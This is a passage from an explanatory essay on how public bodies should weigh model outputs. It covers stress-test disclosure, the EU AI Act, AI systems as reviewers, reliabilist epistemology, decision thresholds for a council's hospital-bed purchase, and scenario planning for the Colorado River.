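Supporters of disclosure start with fairness. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that the reforms would make the Fed more accountable and bring in feedback that improves the models. A bank that knows the equations can also estimate, before it starts lending, how much capital a new line of business will need, and investors can better judge which banks are risky. The Bank Policy Institute argued in 2024 that fears of gaming were misplaced or greatly overstated, but its members stand to gain from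 disclosure, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources. The Fed admits that gaming will increase but, as Barr points out, it did not try to estimate by how much.

Senator Elizabeth Warren rejects predictability as a goal, and Banking Dive quotes her as saying that certainty "is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide". She has a point if the test is meant to discover weaknesses. But since 2020 it has also served as a formula for setting how much capital each bank must hold, so banks can reasonably ask to see it.

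One option is to separate finding banks' weaknesses from setting their capital. According to Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), Barr would tie capital levels less closely to the test's results. The Fed could then surprise the banks without imposing a secret rule on them. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, wants to use the test to find weaknesses and stop using it to set capital. The Bank Policy Institute replied that Barr's approach was bad policy and inconsistent with the law.

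If the two jobs stay together, the Fed can still withhold part of the test. It publishes the equations but releases the final scenarios only after the date on which it measures each bank's holdings, so banks can't rearrange their loans to suit a scenario they haven't seen. To make time for comments, it proposed moving that date from 31 December to 30 September, which means the test would use figures that are three months older.

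The Fed could remedy the ratchet by publishing the results of its own validation. Its internal reviewers look for errors in both directions and have no reason to report only those that cost banks money. The Fed did not publish these results with its proposal, but asked the public whether it should. They may be more useful to outsiders than many more pages of equations.

When a model sets legal requirements, the case for disclosing it seems stronger than the case against, provided that the regulator withholds the scenarios and somebody is paid to look for errors that the banks won't report. The main weakness of the Fed's reform is that the Fed can't undo publication if Barr turns out to be right. Before releasing the models, it could have asked for comments on whether to do so.

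The city has an easier choice, because publishing the model does not change how an infection spreads. It can release the model, the inputs and the review, and withhold only patients' records. The choice would be harder if the council used the model to divide money between hospitals according to how many patients each has on its busiest day. A hospital could then gain money by keeping patients an extra night, so the council would need to check discharge records as well as the model.

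### Legal duties to disclose

Courts sometimes order disclosure when a model affects a particular party. NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, used a model to assess drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and let the drug company Eisai read the model but not run it. In *R (Eisai) v NICE* (2008), the English Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair, because the company needed a working copy to test how the results responded to different assumptions. The court based the duty to disclose on the need for a fair consultation, so the ruling doesn't give every citizen a right to every government model.

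Many simulations used in policy probably fall outside the European Union's AI Act. The Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, not to those that only carry out rules written by people. An epidemic simulation made of equations about infection would therefore not normally count as AI, while a neural network trained on hospital records would. Surrogate models are harder to classify. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission treated some machine learning as outside the definition when it only speeds up an established physical simulation. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

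Even if a system counts as AI, the strictest duties apply only if its use is "high-risk". The listed high-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Forecasting total bed demand does not appear to be one of them, but if the city used the same software to choose which emergency patients get a bed, that use would probably be high-risk.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, document how it works, tell users how accurate it is, and ensure that people can oversee it. Many public bodies that use such a system must also assess its effects on people's rights. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital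 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A council that uses a language model to make forecasts can benefit from other duties sooner. Developers of general-purpose models already have to give documentation to companies that build on their models, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The council can ask its supplier to pass on any documentation it has received on the model's abilities and limits.

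Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers, not to the public, so a council that wants residents to see how its forecast works still has to require public disclosure in the contract.

### AI as a reviewer

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems are poor at judging the quality of research, so they may not be able to make up for the shortage of skilled reviewers. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

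A model that guessed would score 50% on average. It would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs (about 60%) roughly 4% of the time. The best of five guessing models would do that well about one time in six, so even a score of 60% may include some luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

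Bed forecasts differ from safety proposals, and some reviewing tasks have answers that people can check. An AI reviewer can recalculate every total, compare each input with its cited source and look for figures in the wrong units. Spotting the confusion over inflation in the rail competition, or an economy that shrinks by 90% in one year, takes patience more than judgement. A person can confirm each finding in minutes.

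The council can measure how well the AI system finds mistakes before relying on it. The reviewer plants 20 mistakes in a copy of the model and asks the system to find them. Ten could be arithmetic errors and ten could be bad choices, such as using an average from the wrong diseases. If the system finds nine of the arithmetic errors but only two of the bad choices, the council knows that people still need to check the choices. The council should also count false alarms, because a list of 300 suspected errors may take longer to check than the model itself.

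An AI reviewer may also lack independence. If a language model produced the forecast, a reviewer built on the same model is likely to have learned the same mistakes, so the council should at least use a reviewer from a different developer. SR 26-2 doesn't cover the forecasting model or the AI reviewer. A person should therefore sign the review and be able to explain to the councillors why each finding matters.

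## Deciding how much weight the output gets

The council has a probability of 0.68 that the wave will fill more than 600 beds, a review of the model behind that number, and a deadline for its vote. Before deciding how far to rely on the 0.68, it must settle whether a public body may act at all on a model that nobody in the room can follow.

### Trusting a process without following it

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends computer simulations by pointing to their results, much as London defended the use of lithium in medicine. According to its theory, computational reliabilism, a person has good grounds to believe a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. The theory adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good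 one tomorrow, and the drinker can expect this without opening the machine.

For Goldman, the machine only had to be reliable, whether or not the drinker could show that it was. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists have to defend their methods. They name four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations;
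- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

They regard expert knowledge alone as weak evidence and verification and validation as stronger, but they can't measure how much each source adds. Each source also needs evidence of its own reliability, and they admit they don't know where this chain of evidence ends. A council can stop checking when one more check would cost more than it could save.

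A high test score is not enough to justify relying on a model's output. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time on about 1,850 photographs. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because facial features alone can't support that conclusion.

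The share of criminals among passers-by is another reason against using the network on the street. About 40% of the people in the photographs were criminals, but suppose only 1% of passers-by are, and the network is right 95% of the time about both groups. Out of 10,000 passers-by, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent. A model's record in one population is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in another with a very different mix of cases.

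### Rare errors and events without a record

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a few terrible errors can outweigh a long run of successes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket's higher horizontal speed was too large for the number format the software used to store it. One failure barely changes the software's success rate, but no sensible engineer would launch a second Ariane 5 with the same code.

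Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the sources of reliability is missing or inadequate. Engineers could have found the Ariane error by checking the old code against the new rocket's flight path. The reply is fair, but it helps only if somebody notices the missing check before the launch. The city's 20% figure for patients in hospital on the busiest day is a similar case, because the model owner took it from outbreaks of other infections. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) also argues that a model can be accurate in tested cases and still fail to provide knowledge when conditions shift.

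The theory leads to very different conclusions about two models discussed earlier. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has a long record, while the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will automate AI research has no record for the event it forecasts.

| Source of reliability | Hurricane model | Model of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Anyone can compare its tracks with the storms | Outsiders can check the calculation but not the outcome |
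| Robustness analysis | Physics-based models give an independent comparison | A much simpler model supports its main conclusions |
| History | Hundreds of scored forecasts over two seasons | None for full automation, which has never happened |
| Expert knowledge | Forecasters know its habits, such as tracks that swing back and forth | Experts disagree about the main assumptions |

A mayor can therefore rely on the hurricane model's tracks without understanding them. For the model of AI progress, the theory supports trusting the arithmetic but gives no comparable reason to trust the date. The date may still be right, but people who have to plan for it need other reasons to trust it, such as a mechanism they can examine.

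Even a long record may not settle whether to rely on a model or a human forecaster. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether a person or a system is more reliable, because the answer can depend on how broadly one compares them. During Hurricane Lowell, for example, the AI model had a lower average error, but the official forecast was steadier. The model might suit a ship's captain who can change course every few hours, while a mayor who can order only one evacuation might prefer the official forecast.

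### What people affected by a decision are owed

People who lose out from a decision may say that reliability isn't enough and that they are owed reasons. Seth Lazar, in a draft on the political value of explanations, argues that members of a political community must be able to tell whether those in power are using it legitimately, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, bases such a right on people's need to argue their own case and to adapt to the rules they live under. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

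The disagreement matters less for the hurricane model than it might seem. A resident who has to leave home can't get a useful account of the network's calculations. But the mayor can explain why the town trusts the forecast, show how often such forecasts were right, and say what would end the evacuation, all of which the resident can check.

A government that ordered AI companies to wait 60 days before using new AI systems for research would find the order harder to justify if its main evidence were the model of AI progress. It couldn't point to a track record, so it would have to defend the model's assumptions, and the companies would be entitled to dispute each one. The less of a track record a model has, the more explanation its users should give. A council that has neither a track record nor an explanation shouldn't use the model to justify closing a clinic, even if it uses the model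 to decide what to investigate.

### Higher stakes, higher standards

"Most of the time" is also too vague a standard for a vote. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the required reliability should rise with the moral stakes. They borrow an example from philosophy in which someone who wants to make a deposit on Friday sees a long queue and remembers that the bank also opens on Saturdays. The person can rely on memory if a late deposit means a small fine, but should check the opening hours if it means disaster. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what the person *knows*, but the practical advice is the same either way.

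Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability is a property of the user and the system together. They describe a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A developer knows the label can be wrong, but a new user may take it as certain. The robot also draws radiation maps, which currently show radiation only from solid objects, so a police officer who didn't know this could misread the map of a contaminated laboratory. Similarly, a bed forecast could be safe with a councillor who knows what "central scenario" means but unsafe with one who thinks it means "most likely".

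Most users can't check a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a list of the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Needing this information gives up part of reliabilism's original appeal, that users could judge a model entirely from outside. Alvarado (2024) also argues, in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A reviewer who doesn't know how a system works inside won't know which errors to look for.

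### Four levels of use

The earlier checks can support four levels of use. A model gets the highest level whose conditions it meets in full.

| Level | What the checks have to show | Stakes and reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive: the output settles the choice | A long record on the same kind of event, better than a simple baseline; steady results; traced inputs; values set by the decision-makers; no serious review finding left open | Suitable for high stakes only if the record includes severe cases |
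| One input among several | A short record, or one from similar events; the same decision under reasonable changes; a known source for every input that matters; exposed values; an independent review, even if some findings remain open | Suitable for high stakes if separate evidence agrees, or if people can act in stages |
| A source of questions only | No relevant record, or a decision that reverses under reasonable changes; assumptions open to discussion | Suitable for any stakes, because the choice rests on other evidence |
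| Set aside | An important input that is wrong or untraceable, or hidden values, and an owner who can't or won't rerun the model without them | Unsuitable even for small stakes if better evidence is available |

Different outputs from the same model can be given different weights. A planner might treat the European weather centre's AI model as decisive for a storm's track but set aside its forecasts of wind strength. After the Kotz retraction, a bank could likewise set aside the climate scenarios' projected losses for 2050 but keep using their carbon prices.

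The weight also depends on how easily people can undo a mistake. A city that can return unused masks for a full refund may let a fairly new model's output determine how many to order.

The city's model fits the second level. The reviewer has traced its inputs, and the hospital counts from other cities support the 0.68. But the model has no long record with this infection, and nobody has explained the fifth outbreak. The council should use the forecast together with the hospital counts and its doctors' judgement.

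### How wrong the model would have to be

The purchase is worthwhile as long as the probability of passing 600 beds is above the break-even probability of 0.4. The council can therefore ask how far below the model's median of 800 beds the true median would have to be to reverse the decision.

The reviewer's standard deviation for the logarithm of demand was 0.616. On a bell curve, 40% of outcomes lie more than 0.253 standard deviations above the median. The switching point is therefore the median *m* that puts 600 beds exactly that far above it:

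ln(600/*m*) = 0.253 × 0.616, so *m* ≈ 513 beds

That is 36% below the model's 800.

| True median demand | Error in the model's 800 | Probability of passing 600 beds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 beds | None | 0.68 | Buy |
| 700 beds | 12.5% below | 0.60 | Buy |
| 600 beds | 25% below | 0.50 | Buy |
| 513 beds | 36% below | 0.40 | Either |
| 400 beds | 50% below | 0.26 | Don't buy |

The switching point doesn't depend much on the spread. It would be 556 beds with a standard deviation of 0.3 and 466 beds with a standard deviation of 1.0.

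The share of patients in hospital on the busiest day is unlikely to explain a 36% error alone. It would have to be 12.8%, and the lowest share in the five past outbreaks was 14%. Two smaller errors could together produce an error that large. If the fifth outbreak is a recording mistake, the median falls to 600 beds. If, in addition, only 1.7% of infected people go to hospital instead of 2%, the median falls to 510, and the council shouldn't buy.

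An error of 36% is plausible in either direction, given the record of epidemic models. Two of the four curves that British advisers showed in October 2020 were more than double actual deaths by 1 November, although the modellers had been asked for a bad case. The US COVID-19 hub's central projections tended to be too low.

But the council shouldn't refuse to buy just because a large error is plausible. Suppose it gives a probability *q* that the model's forecast is double the true median. The overall probability of passing 600 beds is then

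0.68 × (1 − *q*) + 0.26 × *q*

This falls to 0.4 only when *q* reaches two-thirds. To vote against the beds for this reason, the council would have to put the odds at two to one that the model was too high by a factor of two, and the council has no evidence for that.

A different council might have to give the same model less weight. If it valued each death averted at £1.3 million instead of £2 million, its break-even probability would be 0.62, and a median of about 720 beds would reverse its vote. An error of only 10% would produce that median, and few models of a new disease can be relied on to be more accurate than that.

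### Choosing without a probability

Some councillors may reject the 0.68 because it depends on the reviewer's judgement. Economists have similar doubts about their own forecasts. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how forecasters can map several plausible futures instead of one expected outcome when probabilities may be unknowable. The council still has to choose, so it needs a rule that works without probabilities.

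The council could use minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst regret. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option in that scenario. The council can fill in a table of each option's regret in its three scenarios.

| Regret (£ million) | Low: 400 beds | Central: 800 beds | High: 1,000 beds | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
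| Buy | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Buying has the smaller worst regret, so the rule favours it.

Unlike a count of scenarios, the rule gives the same answer if the model owner adds more low scenarios. But a single extreme scenario can decide the vote, especially in a real analysis where the harm grows with the shortage. If the owner had run only scenarios below 600 beds, the rule would recommend buying nothing.

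With only these two options, the rule is also equivalent to assuming a probability of 0.5, because it recommends buying when the cost is less than half the loss averted. At £20 million, the beds are worth buying whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.68. At £27 million, minimax regret would reject them (a maximum regret of £27 million from buying, against £23 million from not buying), but a probability of 0.68 would justify them (£34 million of expected benefit). A council that has good evidence for 0.68 could lose a lot by ignoring it.

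### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described another approach, called robust decision making, in 2003. It starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which the plan fails. According to a 2018 profile of Lempert in Scientia, analysts run the plan through many possible futures and use statistics to find what separates the futures in which it meets its goals from those in which it doesn't. Decision-makers then change the plan to deal with its weak points and run it again.

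For the city's simple formula, for example, the reviewer gets 45 futures by combining five values for the share infected (10% to 30%, in steps of 5 points), three for the share hospitalised (1%, 2% and 3%) and three for the share in hospital at the peak (15%, 20% and 40%).

| Share in hospital at the peak | Futures | 600 beds are too few | 1,000 beds are too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 6 | 2 |
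| 20% | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 40% | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 26 | 16 |

Neither the owner's two scenarios out of three nor the total of 26 out of 45 is a probability. It is more useful to know that, even after the purchase, the city would run short in two-thirds of the futures with a 40% peak, compared with a fifth of the others. A very fast wave could cause a 40% peak, and the council can prepare for such a wave by arranging to send patients to neighbouring cities, which might cost much less than buying another 1,000 beds.

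### Four hundred futures for the Colorado River

The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, worked with RAND on a study of this kind in 2012. About 40 million people depend on the river. The Bureau used a closely related method to prepare new rules for the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, whose current rules expire in 2026. It assigned no probabilities to future river flows because scientists disagree about how likely each one is.

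The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how it selected 400 possible futures for the river's flow:

| Source of the futures | Number |
|---|---|
| Flows recorded since 1988, rearranged | 36 |
| Climate-model projections | 64 |
| A drying trend with larger swings between years | 100 |
| A severe 16th-century drought, reconstructed and rearranged | 50 |
| Older climate projections combined with ancient wet and dry patterns | 150 |

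An algorithm selected the last two groups to be as different as possible from the futures already in the set and from each other. Before it chose the last group, the analysts removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates because they were implausibly wet. They then compared several ways of running the reservoirs, looking at how well each met its goals across the futures and the conditions in which it failed.

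The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) concludes that there are several ways to balance water deliveries against storage if conditions improve, but that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. This result is useful to the states because it shows that no operating rule can guarantee their supply.

Audubon (2026), a conservation group that commented on the draft with others, welcomed the method and said it showed that repeated emergency measures are not a viable long-term strategy. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that other experts thought the work was too optimistic. They said the cuts were too small in some scenarios and the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity.

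The mix of futures gives the second criticism some support. Just over a quarter of the 400 are drier than the average for 2000 to 2024, so nearly three-quarters are wetter than the drought the region has been living through. A plan that succeeds in most of the set could fail if the past 25 years are now normal. The Bureau partly allowed for this by using the drying futures as the reference for every analysis of when plans fail. In that group, the median flow declines from 13.4 million acre-feet a year in the first period to 12.1 million in the last. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land with water one foot deep.)

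Half of the 64 climate-model futures assume RCP8.5, which is acceptable in a search for weak points but would mislead anyone who treated the futures as equally likely.

The method also couldn't settle who should use less water. The seven states failed to agree, and on 21 August 2026 the US government imposed its own plan. The plan cuts Arizona's share by 27.1%, Nevada's by 16.7% and California's by 10% in 2027 and 2028, according to National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). Nevada sued three days later, alleging among other things that the government had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives. The method can't correct that kind of omission, because it runs its 400 futures only on the plans people give it.

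### Testing policies against AI scenarios

Governments can use scenarios in the same way even when they have no numerical model. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible versions of the world in 2030 so that British departments can test their policies against them. For the first version of the report, in 2023, the team chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. They took two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the implausible ones. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

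The scenarios have no probabilities and leave out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers and pay for it by taxing AI companies' profits in Britain. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the economy booms and creates many new jobs, so the plan could work. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces workers widely and most of the profits go overseas, so the retrained workers might find no jobs and the tax might raise little. The department learns that its plan depends on where the profits go, and it can look for other funding before it needs it.

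These scenarios belong at the third level, as a source of questions. Readers should separate them from the predictions published alongside them. For example, the Government Office for Science's statement that AI capabilities will continue to increase is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

### Acting in stages

A decision-maker who can't trust a forecast today may be able to delay part of the decision until more is known. KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan* reports that the US government will set exact water releases in April 2027, when it knows more about the winter's snow. The rules for the reservoirs last two years at a time within a ten-year framework. The two-year limit lets officials respond to new evidence, but it makes planning harder for the states, and Utah's governor has asked for a longer agreement.

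The city might also be able to delay. Suppose the supplier will reserve the 400 beds for a fee of £2 million, and the council can pay the full £20 million later if early admissions point to a large wave. Suppose also that early admissions correctly signal 90% of the waves that will pass 600 beds, and give a false alarm for 20% of the others. The expected cost of reserving, in millions of pounds, is

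2 + (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.2) × 20 + 0.68 × 0.1 × 50 ≈ 18.9

The expected cost of reserving includes the fee, the cost of beds the council buys later, and the loss from large waves it misses. This total is slightly lower than the £20 million cost of buying now. If early admissions signal only 80% of large waves, the expected cost of reserving rises to £21.0 million and the council should buy now. Acting in stages is therefore worthwhile only when the early signal is reliable and arrives while the supplier can still deliver.

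A staged plan also needs triggers, observations that require someone to review the decision. The Bureau of Reclamation will consult on further action if it projects that Lake Powell will fall below an elevation of 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet. These triggers are clear because anyone can see whether a projection has crossed them, whereas officials would argue about whether a trigger like "if the situation worsens" had been met.

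The city should set triggers for both lower and higher forecasts. If new evidence lowers the median below 513 beds before the council signs the contract, the council should vote again. If the forecast peak rises above 1,000 beds, the city should ask neighbouring cities to prepare for patients. Each trigger needs a named person to watch for it, because councillors who have just won a difficult vote will be reluctant to reopen the decision.

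### The same standard for doing nothing

Decision-makers often ask for strong proof before acting on a warning but none before carrying on as usual. A councillor might say that spending £20 million of public money requires 95% certainty. If the probability is 0.68, the council would then refuse the beds and accept an expected loss of £34 million to save £20 million.

A required probability of 0.95 makes sense only if the regret from an unnecessary purchase is 19 times the regret from failing to make a necessary one, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. The city's regrets are £20 million for an unnecessary purchase and £30 million for failing to make a necessary one, so the break-even probability is 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4. Anyone who wants a higher threshold would need to explain which of those two amounts is wrong.

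Refusing to buy also relies on a forecast that the wave will probably stay at or below 600 beds. The council should put that forecast through the same checks as the model's. An adviser who calls the model too uncertain should say what probability they would use instead and why, since an estimate of 0.3 needs as much support as one of 0.68.

US environmental law builds in some of this discipline by requiring agencies to analyse a "no action" option. For the Colorado, this meant a return to the practice before 2007, with cuts of no more than 600,000 acre-feet a year. The Bureau of Reclamation assessed it alongside the other options, so its weaknesses appeared in the same comparison. (It wasn't quite the same as carrying on, because the current rules were about to expire.)

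The opposite mistake is to accept a warning too easily because the danger is serious. Central banks received the faulty data from Uzbekistan in an estimate that seemed suitably severe for a stress test. A warning deserves the same checking as a reassurance. Higher stakes can justify acting on a lower probability, but they shouldn't change anyone's estimate of that probability.

### The decision record

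The council should write down its reasons on the day it votes. If the probability is 0.68, the extra beds will stand empty in about one case out of three, and people will then say the purchase was a mistake. They may be right, but they should judge it by what the council knew. One page is enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy 400 beds for £20 million before the supplier's deadline |
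| Alternatives rejected | Manage with 600 beds; reserve beds for £2 million and decide later (early admissions would miss one large wave in five) |
| What the model says | 400, 800 or 1,000 beds at the peak if 10%, 20% or 25% of people catch the infection; the owner gave no probabilities |
| Probability used | 0.68 that the wave passes 600 beds, from the reviewer; break-even 0.4 |
| Weight given to the model | One input among several, with hospital counts from other cities and doctors' judgement |
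| Weakest input | 20% of patients in hospital on the busiest day, from five outbreaks of other infections, one of them unexplained |
| Stability | 0.5 without the unexplained outbreak; still buy |
| Record | Counts from other cities support the estimate; no long record with this infection |
| Values | £2 million per death averted, chosen by councillors; below £1.18 million, don't buy |
| Review | By a reviewer whom the council hired and paid; written answers from the owner attached |
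| What would reverse the vote | A median below 513 beds |
| Remaining risk | 0.36 probability that even 1,000 beds are too few; arrange transfers to neighbouring cities |
| Triggers for review | Records from the unexplained outbreak; a new strain; a forecast peak above 1,000 beds |
| Person responsible | The city's director of public health |
| Dissent | One councillor valued a death averted at £1 million and voted against |
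| After the wave | Rerun the original model with the recorded values and publish the errors |
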